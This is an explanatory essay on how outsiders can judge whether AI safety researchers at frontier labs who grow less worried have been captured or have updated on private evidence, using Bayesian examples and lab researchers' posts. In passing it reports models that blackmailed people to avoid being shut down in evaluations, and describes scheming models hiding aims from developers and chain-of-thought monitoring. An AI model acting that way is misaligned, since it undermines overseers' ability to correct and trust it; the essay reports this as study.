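# Telling capture from legitimate updating when AI safety insiders change their minds

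## Why an insider's change of mind is hard to interpret

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Much of it happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers, some of whom worried publicly about the technology before they took the job. Occasionally, one of these researchers starts to sound less worried or stops criticising the company. An insider (a current employee of a frontier lab, here usually one who works on safety) may have seen evidence that changed their assessment, or may have been swayed by pay, colleagues and the wish to fit in. Outsiders, who judge AI risk without a job at a lab or confidential access to one, have little evidence for deciding which happened.

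### Gao's list and the replies to it

In August 2026 Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, raised the suspicion from the inside. Safety research epistemics at labs, he wrote on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, are "extremely distorted". Epistemics here means the habits by which people form and test their beliefs. Gao wanted readers to count the distortion as a cost when they choose where to do safety research, and to bear it in mind if they do join a lab. Other commenters asked for specifics, and he gave a list:

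- Staff have an incentive to do capabilities work (work that makes models more powerful), or safety work that happens to help capabilities or ships in the product.
- When an approach already works, they have an incentive not to think too hard about how it might fail later.
- They come to see making the company faster, and helping it win, as good. Gao thought Anthropic especially bad on this one.
- They trust their eyes over abstract arguments, much more than people elsewhere do.
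- Their stories about how their work helps the world tend to run through tiny changes to something big, at the expense of more ambitious projects.
- They overrate the knowledge inside labs and underrate work outside them.

Gao also suggested looking at what lab staff mispredict. Most items on the list are about how ordinary daily work makes some ideas come easily, and none is about money. At least one, trusting your eyes over an abstract argument, is not clearly a fault. It is often good science, and Gao said LessWrong could use a little more of it. A researcher who has watched a technique work on real models for a year may be right to worry less about an argument that it must fail.

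One commenter agreed with Gao but noted that outsiders cannot easily measure how distorted a lab's thinking is. Lab staff can say almost as fairly that the LessWrong crowd has its own distortions, and then both sides are just restating their prior beliefs. The commenter still guessed that the labs are much worse, and that a capable person with no prior commitments and a lot of time would agree, but admitted that such an inquiry is really hard to do. Another participant remarked that if lab thinking were distorted, we would expect people to be unaware of it. That is true, but people would be equally unaware of a distortion that did not exist, so their unawareness is not evidence either way.

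Gao partly conceded the counter-charge. He wrote that LessWrong has its own distortions, in roughly the opposite direction, and that since low-distortion environments are hard to find, it is best to spend time in both places and try to correct for both. The first commenter had already worried that a post against the labs would win easy applause on LessWrong, which is one incentive an outsider can face. But the commenter also distrusted Gao's concession, because anyone can look like the sensible centre by choosing the two extremes afterwards. Gao replied that he did not believe in sitting in the middle as a rule and thought LessWrong "much closer to sane", so he did not regard the two places as equally distorting.

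### Capture, legitimate updating and private information

Capture is a shift in belief or conduct towards the employer's interest that the evidence does not justify. It can happen without the person noticing, and without bribes or threats. A legitimate update is a change of belief that is justified by the person's evidence, public or private.

Private information is evidence that an insider has and an outsider lacks. Some of it is secret, such as the details of how a company trains a model's character. Some isn't secret but can only be learned by being there. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, gives the example of how people at a company react to evidence of misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its makers did not intend) and whether they would decide well under pressure.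 He estimates that he would learn about as much from all the private information as from seeing two and a half months into the future. Some employees he knows moderately changed their views on misalignment risk because of inside information, while others say it didn't change theirs that much.

Legitimate updating and capture can both happen in one person. Suppose a researcher joins a lab thinking the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Over two years she sees internal results that are twice as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, her odds should fall from 3:7 to 3:14, or about 18%. But she now says 8%. The drop from 30% to 18% is a legitimate update on private information, and the drop from 18% to 8% is capture. An outsider sees only the drop from 30% to 8%. The researcher is not much better placed to separate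 the two, because she doesn't know that the evidence justified only a fall to 18%. She remembers many meetings and results, and the whole change feels to her like learning.

Real cases are messier than this because capture can also affect which evidence a person looks for. The second item on Gao's list could be such a case. A researcher whose technique works, at a company that wants it to work, might run nine experiments that could confirm it and none that could break it. Her results would all be genuine, but a careful person would give them less weight because of the missing experiments. Her failure to do that is the capture, and checking her data would not reveal it.

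Holding private information can also make people worse at weighing it. Someone in the August thread quoted Daniel Ellsberg, the American defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, on how secret clearances affect officials. He said that they soon forget they ever lacked the information and think everyone without it is a fool. They take two or three years to learn how often the secret material is incomplete or wrong, and in the meantime they stop listening to anyone who lacks access. One commenter said this matched their own experience, and added that the vast majority of lab employees have been at a lab for less than two or three years.

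Several features of working at an AI company can lead to capture. Salary and equity (shares or options whose value depends on the company's success) give employees a financial reason not to conclude that the company should stop. Colleagues supply most of the arguments a person hears, along with the approval that a dissenter risks losing. Status comes from being near the biggest projects and the people who run them. A heavy workload leaves little time to ask whether the work is a good idea. Employees are also rewarded for results that help the next model or the product, whether or not those results improve safety. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, which a critic named Remmelt had posted by April 2024, argues that working long hours at a for-profit company among people paid like you makes it harder to judge whether you are on the right course. The pressure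 has probably grown. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he had been relatively well insulated from the commercial side, but that staying insulated is probably harder now.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes the process from memory in *What just happened?* (2026). He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that the social dynamics there warped his reasoning further. He recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help safety by relieving a "compute overhang", a stock of hardware that a later breakthrough could suddenly put to use. Ngo says he flinched away from the possibility of no longer taking Altman's claims at face value. Then he heard that Altman planned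 to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase that stock. The contradiction shocked him because it was larger than any he had been able to consider.

Ngo now argues that the labs corrupted the whole field, and a story about his own corruption suits that argument, which is a reason to treat the story with some caution. But it is somewhat more credible because it embarrasses him and describes a specific argument and a moment when he didn't think about it. A commenter under the post doubted that intelligence protects anyone, since cleverer people just produce cleverer justifications.

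### What depends on the answer

Whether an outsider should defer to insiders about how dangerous AI is depends on what the outsider thinks explains most of the insiders' optimism. If it is private information, the outsider should move towards their view, and if it is capture, the outsider should disregard their optimism. A similar difficulty arises with any group whose opinions are unusual. In the discussion of *Ingroup deference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one position is that outsiders' views deserve more weight if a group's beliefs were odd from the start. The objection is that an odd group with a good track record has earned some trust. Consulting the safety field as a whole does not avoid the difficulty. One critic guesses that more than half of the field's talent works at frontier labs, in which case the labs' incentives already influence its general mood about how hard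 the safety problem is.

Career advice depends on the same judgement. Joe Rogero (2025), in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, calls helping with frontier capabilities research, as a very strong default, "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make", and thinks that people who plan to do only safety work at a lab misunderstand the lab's priorities. Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is among the most pessimistic organisations in the field. Remmelt complained that 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, still listed lab jobs as "handpicked" for people who want to tackle the world's most pressing problems, and a participant in the August 2026 thread wanted somebody to tell the charity to stop. An adviser who takes capture seriously has to predict how trustworthy a candidate's judgement will be after three years in the job, including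 their judgement about whether to leave, even if the candidate is clear-headed today.

Regulators have to decide how much weight to give to what employees tell them. An employee who testifies that the company's safeguards are adequate is saying what the company would like to hear, so capture could explain the testimony. Capture explains a warning less well, but not every warning clearly goes against the employer's interest. About 1,300 employees of the main Western labs, including senior people, have signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress, and slowing the whole industry would hold back their employers' competitors as well. A regulator who discounts every reassurance may also be slow to notice when the risk is falling, because insiders would probably be the first to know.

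### Optimism and accommodation

People who say that a researcher has been captured may mean either of two things. The researcher may have become more optimistic about the risk, or may think the risk is as high as ever but have become more accommodating, by being less critical in public and more willing to work with the company and on its terms.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic writes that he is more optimistic than he has ever been about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He cites a test in which one AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and a second model judges the transcripts. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on this test between May and November 2025. After the company added training data aimed at stopping models from blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, the rate of blackmail fell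 to essentially zero and stayed there. Leike calls the test very imperfect. It is also Anthropic's own test of its own models, although he reports that OpenAI's and Google's models improved over about the same period.

Earlier in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". The memo raised an alarm inside the company, which doesn't quite fit a simple account of capture, in which he would have grown steadily more comfortable. Still, outsiders learned of the memo only from the post in which he withdrew it.

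Even Leike's optimism needs careful description, because he writes that aligning systems much smarter than people remains unsolved. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), sees models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, nevertheless describes most current models as pretty well aligned. An insider can become more optimistic about today's models, or about the odds that a solution exists, without expecting things to go well, because someone still has to do the work. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Transformer quotes in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and serious investment in safety could bring it down to 7%.

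Paul Christiano, whose writing did much to shape the field's approach to alignment, had no such optimism when he moved closer to a lab. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, to serve on its Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that most people could die if superintelligence arrives without better alignment. He says he holds no OpenAI equity.

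That did not satisfy one critic in the discussion, who wrote that AGI companies had heavily captured AI safety and who took the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about them. This complaint is about conduct, so Christiano's risk estimate does not answer it, but the power that comes with the seat might. Another participant quoted OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, under which the committee can halt the release of a model. A third thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to talk sense to powerful institutions while others stay independent. On that view, accommodation can be a deliberate trade, and whether it was a good one depends on how the committee uses its power.

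Readers cannot tell from the tone of Christiano's statement how much he has given up, because he told them that being a director made him write more softly than he otherwise would. One commenter found it funny that he was softening his writing just as the news filled with stories about rogue AIs. Another thought the post was stark by his earlier standards, and suggested that the directorship had softened it while the nearness of the danger had made it harsher.

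## Set out the rival explanations and what each predicts

An insider who sounds calmer than people expected may have changed only their tone. Christiano, for example, says a directorship changed his tone. There are at least four other explanations, and more than one can be true of the same person.

The insider may have private evidence, such as unpublished test results, that justifies the optimism. Or the evidence may be public, and the insider has followed it more closely than the critics have. This explanation fits part of Leike's case, since he described the test results he relies on and outsiders can argue about them. Motivated belief is a conclusion that a person would not have reached from the evidence alone, but was led to by their wishes. A selection effect is a difference between groups caused by who joins or stays, without any individual changing their mind. With changed speech,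 the insider believes what they always believed but says less of it, out of loyalty or tact, or because of a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which an employee promises not to criticise the company.

Optimism based on good evidence, private or public, is a legitimate update. Motivated belief is capture, and a change only in what people say often is too. Selection is neither, because opinions within the company end up convenient for it without anyone changing their mind.

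| Explanation | Before joining | During employment | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | About as worried as peers who never join | Worry falls after the person sees internal results, and colleagues with the same access move the same way | Stays calm, and can cite more public support as the results come out |
| Public evidence | About as worried as peers who never join | Worry falls in step with that of well-read outsiders | No change |
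| Motivated belief | About as worried as peers who never join | Worry falls as pay, friendships and responsibility grow, whatever the results | Worry slowly returns, unless the person keeps shares or close friends at the company |
| Selection | Already calmer than people who turned such jobs down | Individuals stay put; the group grows calmer as worried members leave | Leavers are more worried than stayers |
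| Changed speech | Speaks freely | Softer in public, as worried as ever in private | Speaks freely again at once, unless a contract forbids it |

Private evidence and motivated belief are the hardest pair to tell apart. In both cases, ordinary worry falls during employment and the person is sincere. Colleagues with the same access usually have the same employer, so their agreement doesn't help much. In principle, the two should be easier to distinguish after someone leaves, because inside information eventually becomes public. If Shlegeris is right that it gives about two and a half months of foresight, someone who left a year ago should be able to defend their optimism from the public record.

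### Selective hiring

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (Vojta Kovarik, 2025) illustrates the selection explanation with a toy case. It starts from the premise that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances. Suppose an AI company must choose between two actions. The first has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise no effect, and the second is certain to lose the company 20% of its market share. If the company considers only market share, it will choose the first, because the expected loss is 10% rather than 20%.

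Suppose people's guesses about the danger vary at random, and the company hires only those who guess low enough to find the gamble acceptable. Then every employee sincerely but mistakenly thinks the gamble is right, and so doesn't object. Nobody needs to plan this, and Kovarik expects most such mechanisms to arise by themselves because companies that have them do better. He offers his list as proof that a company can be untrustworthy while all its staff are decent people, not as an accurate picture of any real lab.

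Selection alone can produce a large gap between insiders and outsiders. Suppose researchers' estimates of the risk, expressed as log-odds (the natural logarithm of a probability divided by its complement), follow a normal distribution centred on 10%, or about −2.20, with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of researchers then think the risk is between 4% and 23%. If only people below 10% join a lab, the joiners' average is 0.80 standard deviations below the centre, at about −3.00, which corresponds to 4.8%. The people who stay out average about −1.40, or 20%. In a survey, insiders would put the risk at roughly a quarter of the outsiders' figure, though everyone has seen the same evidence and nobody has changed their mind.

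We can't tell from the gap alone who is right. In Kovarik's case the true risk is 10%, so the joiners' estimate is too low. If the true risk were 4%, the joiners would be close and the people outside would be far off.

Selective departures can even look like a general change of mind. Suppose twenty researchers join with the same estimate of AI risk, and over two years ten drift upwards and ten downwards by the same amount, for no good reason. If the ten who became more worried leave, the ten who remain can all truthfully report that they have grown more optimistic since joining. An outsider who interviews current staff will find a unanimous trend, although the average change among the original twenty was zero.

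Gao, who worked at OpenAI, replied to Kovarik with guesses about which mechanisms are real. He called selective hiring "very real". He wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that people who care a lot often leave, largely because of the stress. He guessed that the vast majority of staff do not take seriously the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work).

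Gao was much less convinced by two of Kovarik's other mechanisms. The first was that a company could keep the relevant facts in separate teams, so that no one sees the full danger. Gao thought this was probably not a major factor, at least not yet. Teams in a large company fail to talk to one another anyway, and he doubted that the missing information would make many people worried. The second was that companies fire dissenters. Gao could think of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on beliefs about extinction risk, and he considered the circumstances complicated. Most of the worried people who left had felt sidelined or unhappy.

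Another commenter did not think this excused the company. If worried people don't apply, and those already there feel sidelined and leave, the obvious reading is that the company filtered them out. Gao's complaint that labs favour safety work that is useful for capabilities or the product gives this some support. He is one employee guessing about one lab, but he confirmed some of the critics' suspicions and rejected others, which is more useful than a one-sided answer.

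His guesses also concern the whole workforce, while safety teams draw on people who do worry. For safety researchers, the filter probably selects people who are worried enough to want the job but not so worried that they refuse it.

The same pattern appears in earlier forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that, in a collection of public predictions, the median AGI researcher expected it about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. ("Optimistic" here means expecting AI early, not expecting it to be safe.) People who expect AI soon seem more likely to enter the field, but AI Impacts admits that expertise could also explain the gap. It attributes most of the bias to the experts because they are a much smaller group than everyone else. This reasoning would not apply to AI safety if, as one critic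 guessed, more than half of the field's talent works at frontier labs. Selection would then skew the people outside the labs about as much as those inside, as it does in the worked case.

### What one report is worth

An outsider usually has to start from one insider's statement that things look good, rather than from group averages. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab's internal evidence is reassuring and a 50% chance that the insider is captured. Suppose also that an unbiased insider reports optimism 90% of the time if the evidence is reassuring and 10% of the time if it is not, while a captured insider reports optimism 90% of the time either way.

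If the evidence is reassuring, both kinds of insider report optimism 90% of the time. If it is not, half of the insiders report optimism 10% of the time and the other half 90%, so the chance of an optimistic report is 50%. An optimistic report is therefore 1.8 times as likely if the evidence is reassuring as if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5). Hearing one moves the outsider's odds that the evidence is reassuring from 3:7 to 5.4:7, or from 30% to about 44%.

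The same optimistic report should also make the outsider think the speaker is more likely to be captured. The outsider expects the evidence to be bad, so they expect an unbiased insider to give this report only 34% of the time, compared with 90% for a captured one. The chance of capture therefore rises from 50% to about 73%. The report justifies both changes in belief, but people who argue about insiders tend to notice only one.

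A pessimistic report has a 10% chance of appearing if the evidence is reassuring and a 50% chance if it isn't, so it lowers the outsider's probability that the evidence is reassuring from 30% to about 8%. The chance of capture falls to about 13%. Testimony against interest is stronger evidence because captured people seldom give it, so whoever gives it is probably reporting what they saw. The next table shows the chance that the evidence is reassuring, starting from 30%, for different degrees of suspicion.

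| Chance that the insider is captured | After an optimistic report | After a pessimistic report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 5% |
| 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 90% | 32% | 19% |

At 90% suspicion an optimistic report is nearly worthless, but a pessimistic one still removes about a third of the outsider's hope.

A second optimistic report adds little if the two insiders share a company culture that captures both or neither. The outsider should then go only to about 46%, hardly higher than after one report. If each insider is captured independently, two optimistic reports should bring the outsider to about 58%.

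The case for testimony against interest depends on the assumption that captured insiders sound worried 10% of the time. A lab may like its staff to sound thoughtful, and people there may lose nothing by saying that alignment is a hard, unsolved problem. If captured insiders say such things 40% of the time, hearing one lowers the outsider's estimate of the chance of capture only from 30% to about 14%. Warnings deserve extra weight when they go against the speaker's interests, as when an insider says that a particular model should not ship. Other warnings may not meet that test, because an alarming description of a model's abilities can help to sell it and a former employee may have a grudge.

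### Aumann's agreement theorem

Ideal reasoners would need none of this. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Honest reasoners who share priors and trust each other's reasoning can therefore reach agreement by announcing their probabilities, without exchanging arguments.

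To see why, suppose an insider and an outsider both start at 20%, or odds of 1:4, for some catastrophe. The insider sees internal results that halve the odds, which gives 1:8, or 11%. The outsider has separate evidence that triples them, which gives 3:4, or 43%. When the insider announces 11%, the outsider can work backwards from the shared starting point and infer that the insider saw something that halves the odds. The outsider applies that to 3:4 and gets 3:8. The insider makes the matching inference from the figure of 43% and also gets 3:8. Both now think the risk is 27%, and the insider has disclosed no secrets. (If their evidence overlapped, for instance because both had read the same paper, this shortcut would count it twice and they would need to say more.)

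Almost every assumption in the example fails between lab staff and their critics. If the insider had started from 10%, an announcement of 11% would imply slightly alarming internal evidence, but an outsider who assumed they had both started from the same probability would take it as good news. Public statements are also a poor guide to private probabilities once someone has softened their writing. Even frank numbers may refer to different events. A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and the definition and time limit vary from speaker to speaker. Inferring the evidence from a number also requires confidence that evidence produced the number, and someone who suspects capture lacks that confidence.

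A lasting disagreement shows that some assumption has failed, but not which one, and an outsider who concludes that the insider is dishonest has skipped several other explanations. In the discussion of Kovarik's post, one commenter could not understand how people who work on the same projects every day, with the same evidence, could disagree so much about the danger and not care to resolve it, and wondered whether the labs enforce a taboo. Gao thought no taboo was necessary. He wrote that most people care more about pay, pleasant colleagues and their families than about settling deep philosophical disagreements at work. He added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, so groups of newcomers brought the cultures of Google or Amazon with them. If he is right, colleagues at the same lab don't meet Aumann's conditions either, because many of them have never formed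 a careful estimate that anyone else could learn.

### Why motives and priors look alike

An outsider can't reliably detect motivated belief by watching how a person responds to news. Someone who accepts every reassuring result and finds fault with every alarming one looks biased, but a person with good earlier reasons for optimism would do the same, and would be right to treat a surprising alarm as a probable mistake. Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same visible behaviour, so that the behaviour cannot decide between them. The political scientist Andrew Little showed in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021) that bias and different prior beliefs are equivalent in this sense under a natural model of motivated belief. A directional motive is a wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one.

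In the model, a person wants to stay close to what the evidence supports but also enjoys believing some things more than others. *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, a draft note by Little (2022), gives the solution. The person's belief in each possibility is the probability the evidence supports, multiplied by e to the power v, where v is how much they like believing that possibility, and rescaled so that the results add up to 1. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the likelihood of the evidence in place of e to the power v, so a wish acts on beliefs just as a piece of evidence would.

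The researcher from the earlier example joined a lab at 30%, saw results that justified 18% and ended at 8%, so her wishes multiplied her odds of catastrophe by about 0.41. A colleague with no such wishes who joined at 15% and saw the same results would also end at 8%. Any later news would move them identically, so no one could tell from their reactions which of them has a motive. Little calls such a counterpart a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent" and proves that every motivated reasoner in the model has one. An insider who shows that their views follow from reasonable assumptions by Bayes' rule has therefore not shown that wishes played no part, because such an account is always available.

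The researcher's earlier statement that the risk was 30% would distinguish her from the colleague, but not from someone who started at 30% and saw stronger internal evidence than she did.

Experimenters have got around this problem by supplying something that ordinary observation lacks. Some give people information of known reliability, so that there is a correct response to compare with theirs. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Michael Thaler asked subjects factual questions and had them give a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them that the answer was above or below that number. Since subjects thought the two equally likely, the message gave an unbiased reasoner no clue about whether the source was honest. Subjects nevertheless judged its honesty in ways that fitted their politics, on topics including immigration, crime,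 climate change and gun laws.

Other experiments assign the motive at random or vary the order of information. The order shouldn't matter to an unbiased reasoner. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) applies this principle in two experiments about American ballot propositions. In one, participants learned which party tended to support a proposal either before or after they read reasons for and against it. The order made no difference, although party endorsements had a large effect on how people said they would vote.

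In the other experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against the proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people on the "for" side were about 7% more likely to back the proposal than people on the "against" side. When participants knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari found suggestive evidence that people paid more attention to information they could use, though the effect on what they remembered was small and not statistically significant. They speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters, because arguing is a large part of what they do.

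The participants were online volunteers judging proposals that few of them cared about. The size of the effect does not transfer to people whose careers depend on the answer, but the design might. Someone could give lab researchers a safety assessment with the company's name removed, tell a random half at the start that it describes their employer's model, and tell the others only after they had read it. If those told at the start were less worried, private evidence could not explain the difference, because the groups were assigned at random.

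Outside experiments, a set of beliefs that cannot all be true is a weaker sign. One commenter on Kovarik's post noted that many employees think their company's survival lowers the risk, because they expect it to use power better than whichever company would replace it. This can be a sensible belief, but people at many different companies hold it, and at least some of them must be wrong. The pattern could come from selection, if everyone joins the company they already trust most, or from motivated belief. It could also come from private evidence, if every company looks better from the inside, but a careful employee would notice that rivals' staff say the same.

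### The same analysis for outsiders

All five explanations also apply to outsiders who think the risk is high. Few people who consider the danger negligible take a job at an organisation whose purpose is to reduce it. In the worked case, the people who stayed out of labs averaged 20%, twice the middle estimate for the whole field, even though nobody's reasoning was biased. Selection can also distort comparison groups. If professional forecasters who become alarmed about AI leave forecasting to work on safety, those who remain will look calm.

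Outside researchers have motives too. Donors fund safety organisations because they think the risk is high, and a writer who has warned of disaster for ten years has a reputation to protect. Money seems the weakest of these motives, since many outside safety researchers could earn far more at a lab. Status is harder to dismiss because a community can easily give it to its gloomiest members. Outsiders may also exaggerate in public to get politicians' attention, or hold back criticism because they hope to work with a lab later. If arguing activates motivated reasoning, the effect should be at least as strong in a full-time campaigner as in an engineer who rarely debates the subject.

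The existence of an incentive is not evidence of bias. Anyone can explain away a reassuring insider by pointing to equity, and can just as easily explain away a worried outsider by pointing to donations. If a captured outsider sounds worried 90% of the time whatever the evidence shows, capture is again as likely as not, and both people are reporting on the same question, then a worried outsider lowers the odds that the evidence is reassuring by the same factor of 1.8 by which an optimistic insider raises them. A reader who hears both should end up back at 30%. Bias on both sides would produce the usual pattern of calm insiders and alarmed outsiders, so that pattern should change the reader's estimate very little. An outside critic who says that the evidence has turned out to be reassuring is far more informative, and would raise the estimate from 30% to about 68%.

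Assuming that insiders and outsiders are equally likely to be captured may be unfair to outsiders, whose financial stake is usually smaller. If outsiders have a 20% chance of capture, the worried outsider's view counts for more than the calm insider's, and a reader who hears both should end up with an estimate of about 18%. But we shouldn't judge a researcher's change of mind as if she had no biases before she joined a lab. In Little's model, leaving a community that rewards worry removes a wish to believe the risk is high, and joining a lab adds a wish to believe it is low, so both changes lower her estimate. Some of a new employee's optimism may come from losing an outsider's bias.

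## Estimate how much insiders know that outsiders do not

An insider who has become less worried about AI risk can always say that outsiders haven't seen the evidence. Unseen evidence justifies a large change of mind only if there is a lot of it, so an outsider should begin by estimating how much there is.

### The crystal-ball estimate

In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris guessed that the private information that normally comes with a job at a frontier lab would be as useful to him as knowing now everything he will know in two and a half months. He counted only information that helps to make AI go well. He says he isn't very sure of the figure. It is close to the median guess of the lab employees he asked, though he would like somebody to run a proper survey.

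The figure applies to someone as well placed as Shlegeris, who follows the rumours and talks to lab researchers all the time. The researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others sometimes volunteer what sound like important trade secrets. A reader who relies on newspapers and published papers would learn more from a job at a lab than he would.

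Employees don't know everything either, because companies keep some information within particular teams and staff have to wait like everyone else to learn what competitors are doing. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee has more than half of the knowledge advantage that the company's chief executive has over an outside researcher like him. If months of foresight simply add up, that puts the chief executive less than five months ahead of him.

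This kind of lead does not grow with time in the job. Someone who has worked at a lab for two years is still only about two and a half months ahead, because most of what she learned in the first year has since come out. If the evidence justified the whole fall for the researcher who went from 30% to 8% over two years, and it arrived evenly, about nine tenths of it is public by now. A well-connected outsider who also started at 30%, and who read the public part as she did, should be at about 9%. If outsiders like that are still at 25%, her private information explains little of the gap, and they mostly disagree with her about evidence that both sides have. Evidence doesn't really arrive evenly, though, and one striking internal result last month could explain more of the gap.

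### Safety practice, capabilities and algorithms

Shlegeris divides the private information into three areas and considers safety practice the most important. Lab staff know much more than outsiders about how their companies train current models to behave, what goes wrong, and how they fix problems and prevent misuse. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders know very little about how frontier labs do it. How a company combines safety training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, might also matter a lot to anyone judging the risk of scheming. A scheming model hides its real aims from its developers.

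He counts knowledge of how a company's people behave as part of the same area, though what employees learn about one company may not apply to another.

Shlegeris reports that inside information about safety practice moderately changed some employees' views on misalignment risk and had less effect on others. He does not say in which direction the first group moved, so his report is not evidence that inside information is reassuring, but it does suggest how large the effect can be. If "moderately" means something like halving the odds, inside information could move the researcher's estimate from 30% to 18%, but not to 8%.

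Model capabilities come second. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first phase of training, mostly on text) about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, secret for about ten months. Shlegeris counts from November 2023, when an early version called Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. Both delays are far longer than two and a half months, but he treats them as exceptions from a period when OpenAI faced less competition. By May 2026 he thought companies were releasing models soon after they finished testing them. Anthropic was then holding back a model called Mythos, but had published evaluation results a month after its staff began using it.

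Insiders are sometimes as surprised as anyone. ChatGPT's success seems to have astonished the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was much better than most employees of American labs expected. With GPT-4 and o1, insiders knew before outsiders that models had become stronger, which is not an obvious reason to worry less.

Shlegeris puts algorithms last. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are not far behind the labs' own even though their developers have less computing power and worse data, which suggests that the labs have few decisive secrets. But he cautions that many open-weight models probably learned partly from the output of closed ones, so their developers may be further behind in methods than the models appear to be.

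He gives three cases in which a secret about algorithms did matter for safety. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which developers use to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. OpenAI learned well before outsiders that doing more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not bring massive gains. It was also secretive at first about applying reinforcement learning to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about this. All three secrets are now public. He would still like to know how labs train their reasoning models, because rewarding the final answers might also change the written reasoning that safety researchers rely on to catch bad behaviour.

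### Objections to the estimate

A lab job lets people do things as well as get information. One commenter on Buck Shlegeris's post argued that a researcher would learn less from reading everything inside a lab than from running her own experiments there, or asking her own questions of people who had run experiments. Shlegeris had set aside the benefits of access to newer models, so the comment adds to his estimate more than it corrects it.

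Practical skill builds up over years, which weakens the claim that insiders' lead stays constant. Friendships and loyalty to the company also build up, and an outsider can't easily tell which of these is behind a researcher's confidence. But practical knowledge often leads to a test that somebody else can repeat. If two years of experiments taught a researcher that a certain kind of misbehaviour is easy to remove, she can usually describe an experiment that would show it on an open-weight model.

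Another commenter thought that labs had kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that these secrets leaked more to other labs than to the developers of open-weight models. People inside a lab may also work on an idea for years before the lab knows it will succeed. The commenter couldn't reconcile this with the small gap between open and closed models, and suggested that copying from closed models may close more of the gap than Shlegeris thinks, that open models may be worse than they look, or that the secrets may not matter much.

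If the open models are worse than they look, Shlegeris has underestimated the labs' secrets. One participant argued that they are worse, because open-weight developers concentrate on coding and similar tasks and have weaker incentives to keep test questions out of their training data. But the same participant attributed most of the labs' lead to computing power, which is not a secret. And knowing a trade secret that makes models more capable usually doesn't help much in judging whether they are safe.

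Readers also disagreed about character training, Shlegeris's main example. One couldn't see why companies would guard it closely, since it seems less commercially valuable than methods for making models stronger, and there is a better moral case for publishing it. Another replied that it is already fairly open. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written about its models' characters and worked on an open implementation. If so, the safety secrets are smaller than Shlegeris thinks.

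The last objection is that working inside a lab can make some things harder to understand. Staff who are sure they know how to build some capability may ignore outside research on it, much as established companies have sometimes known about a startup and dismissed it. An employee's real advantage is then what she learns inside minus what she stops learning from outside, and Shlegeris's figure doesn't account for that loss.

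### Events since May 2026

Shlegeris expected the gap between what insiders and outsiders know to shrink in the short term, as competition pushed companies to release models sooner. It might later grow a great deal if one company's AI systems began to speed up its own research. A company sure of its lead over competitors would have less reason to release its best models, and fewer rumours might get out just as the information became more important. The public might then hear about decisions only after it was too late to change them. He also expected companies to sell more finished products, such as coding agents, from which outsiders learn less about the underlying model.

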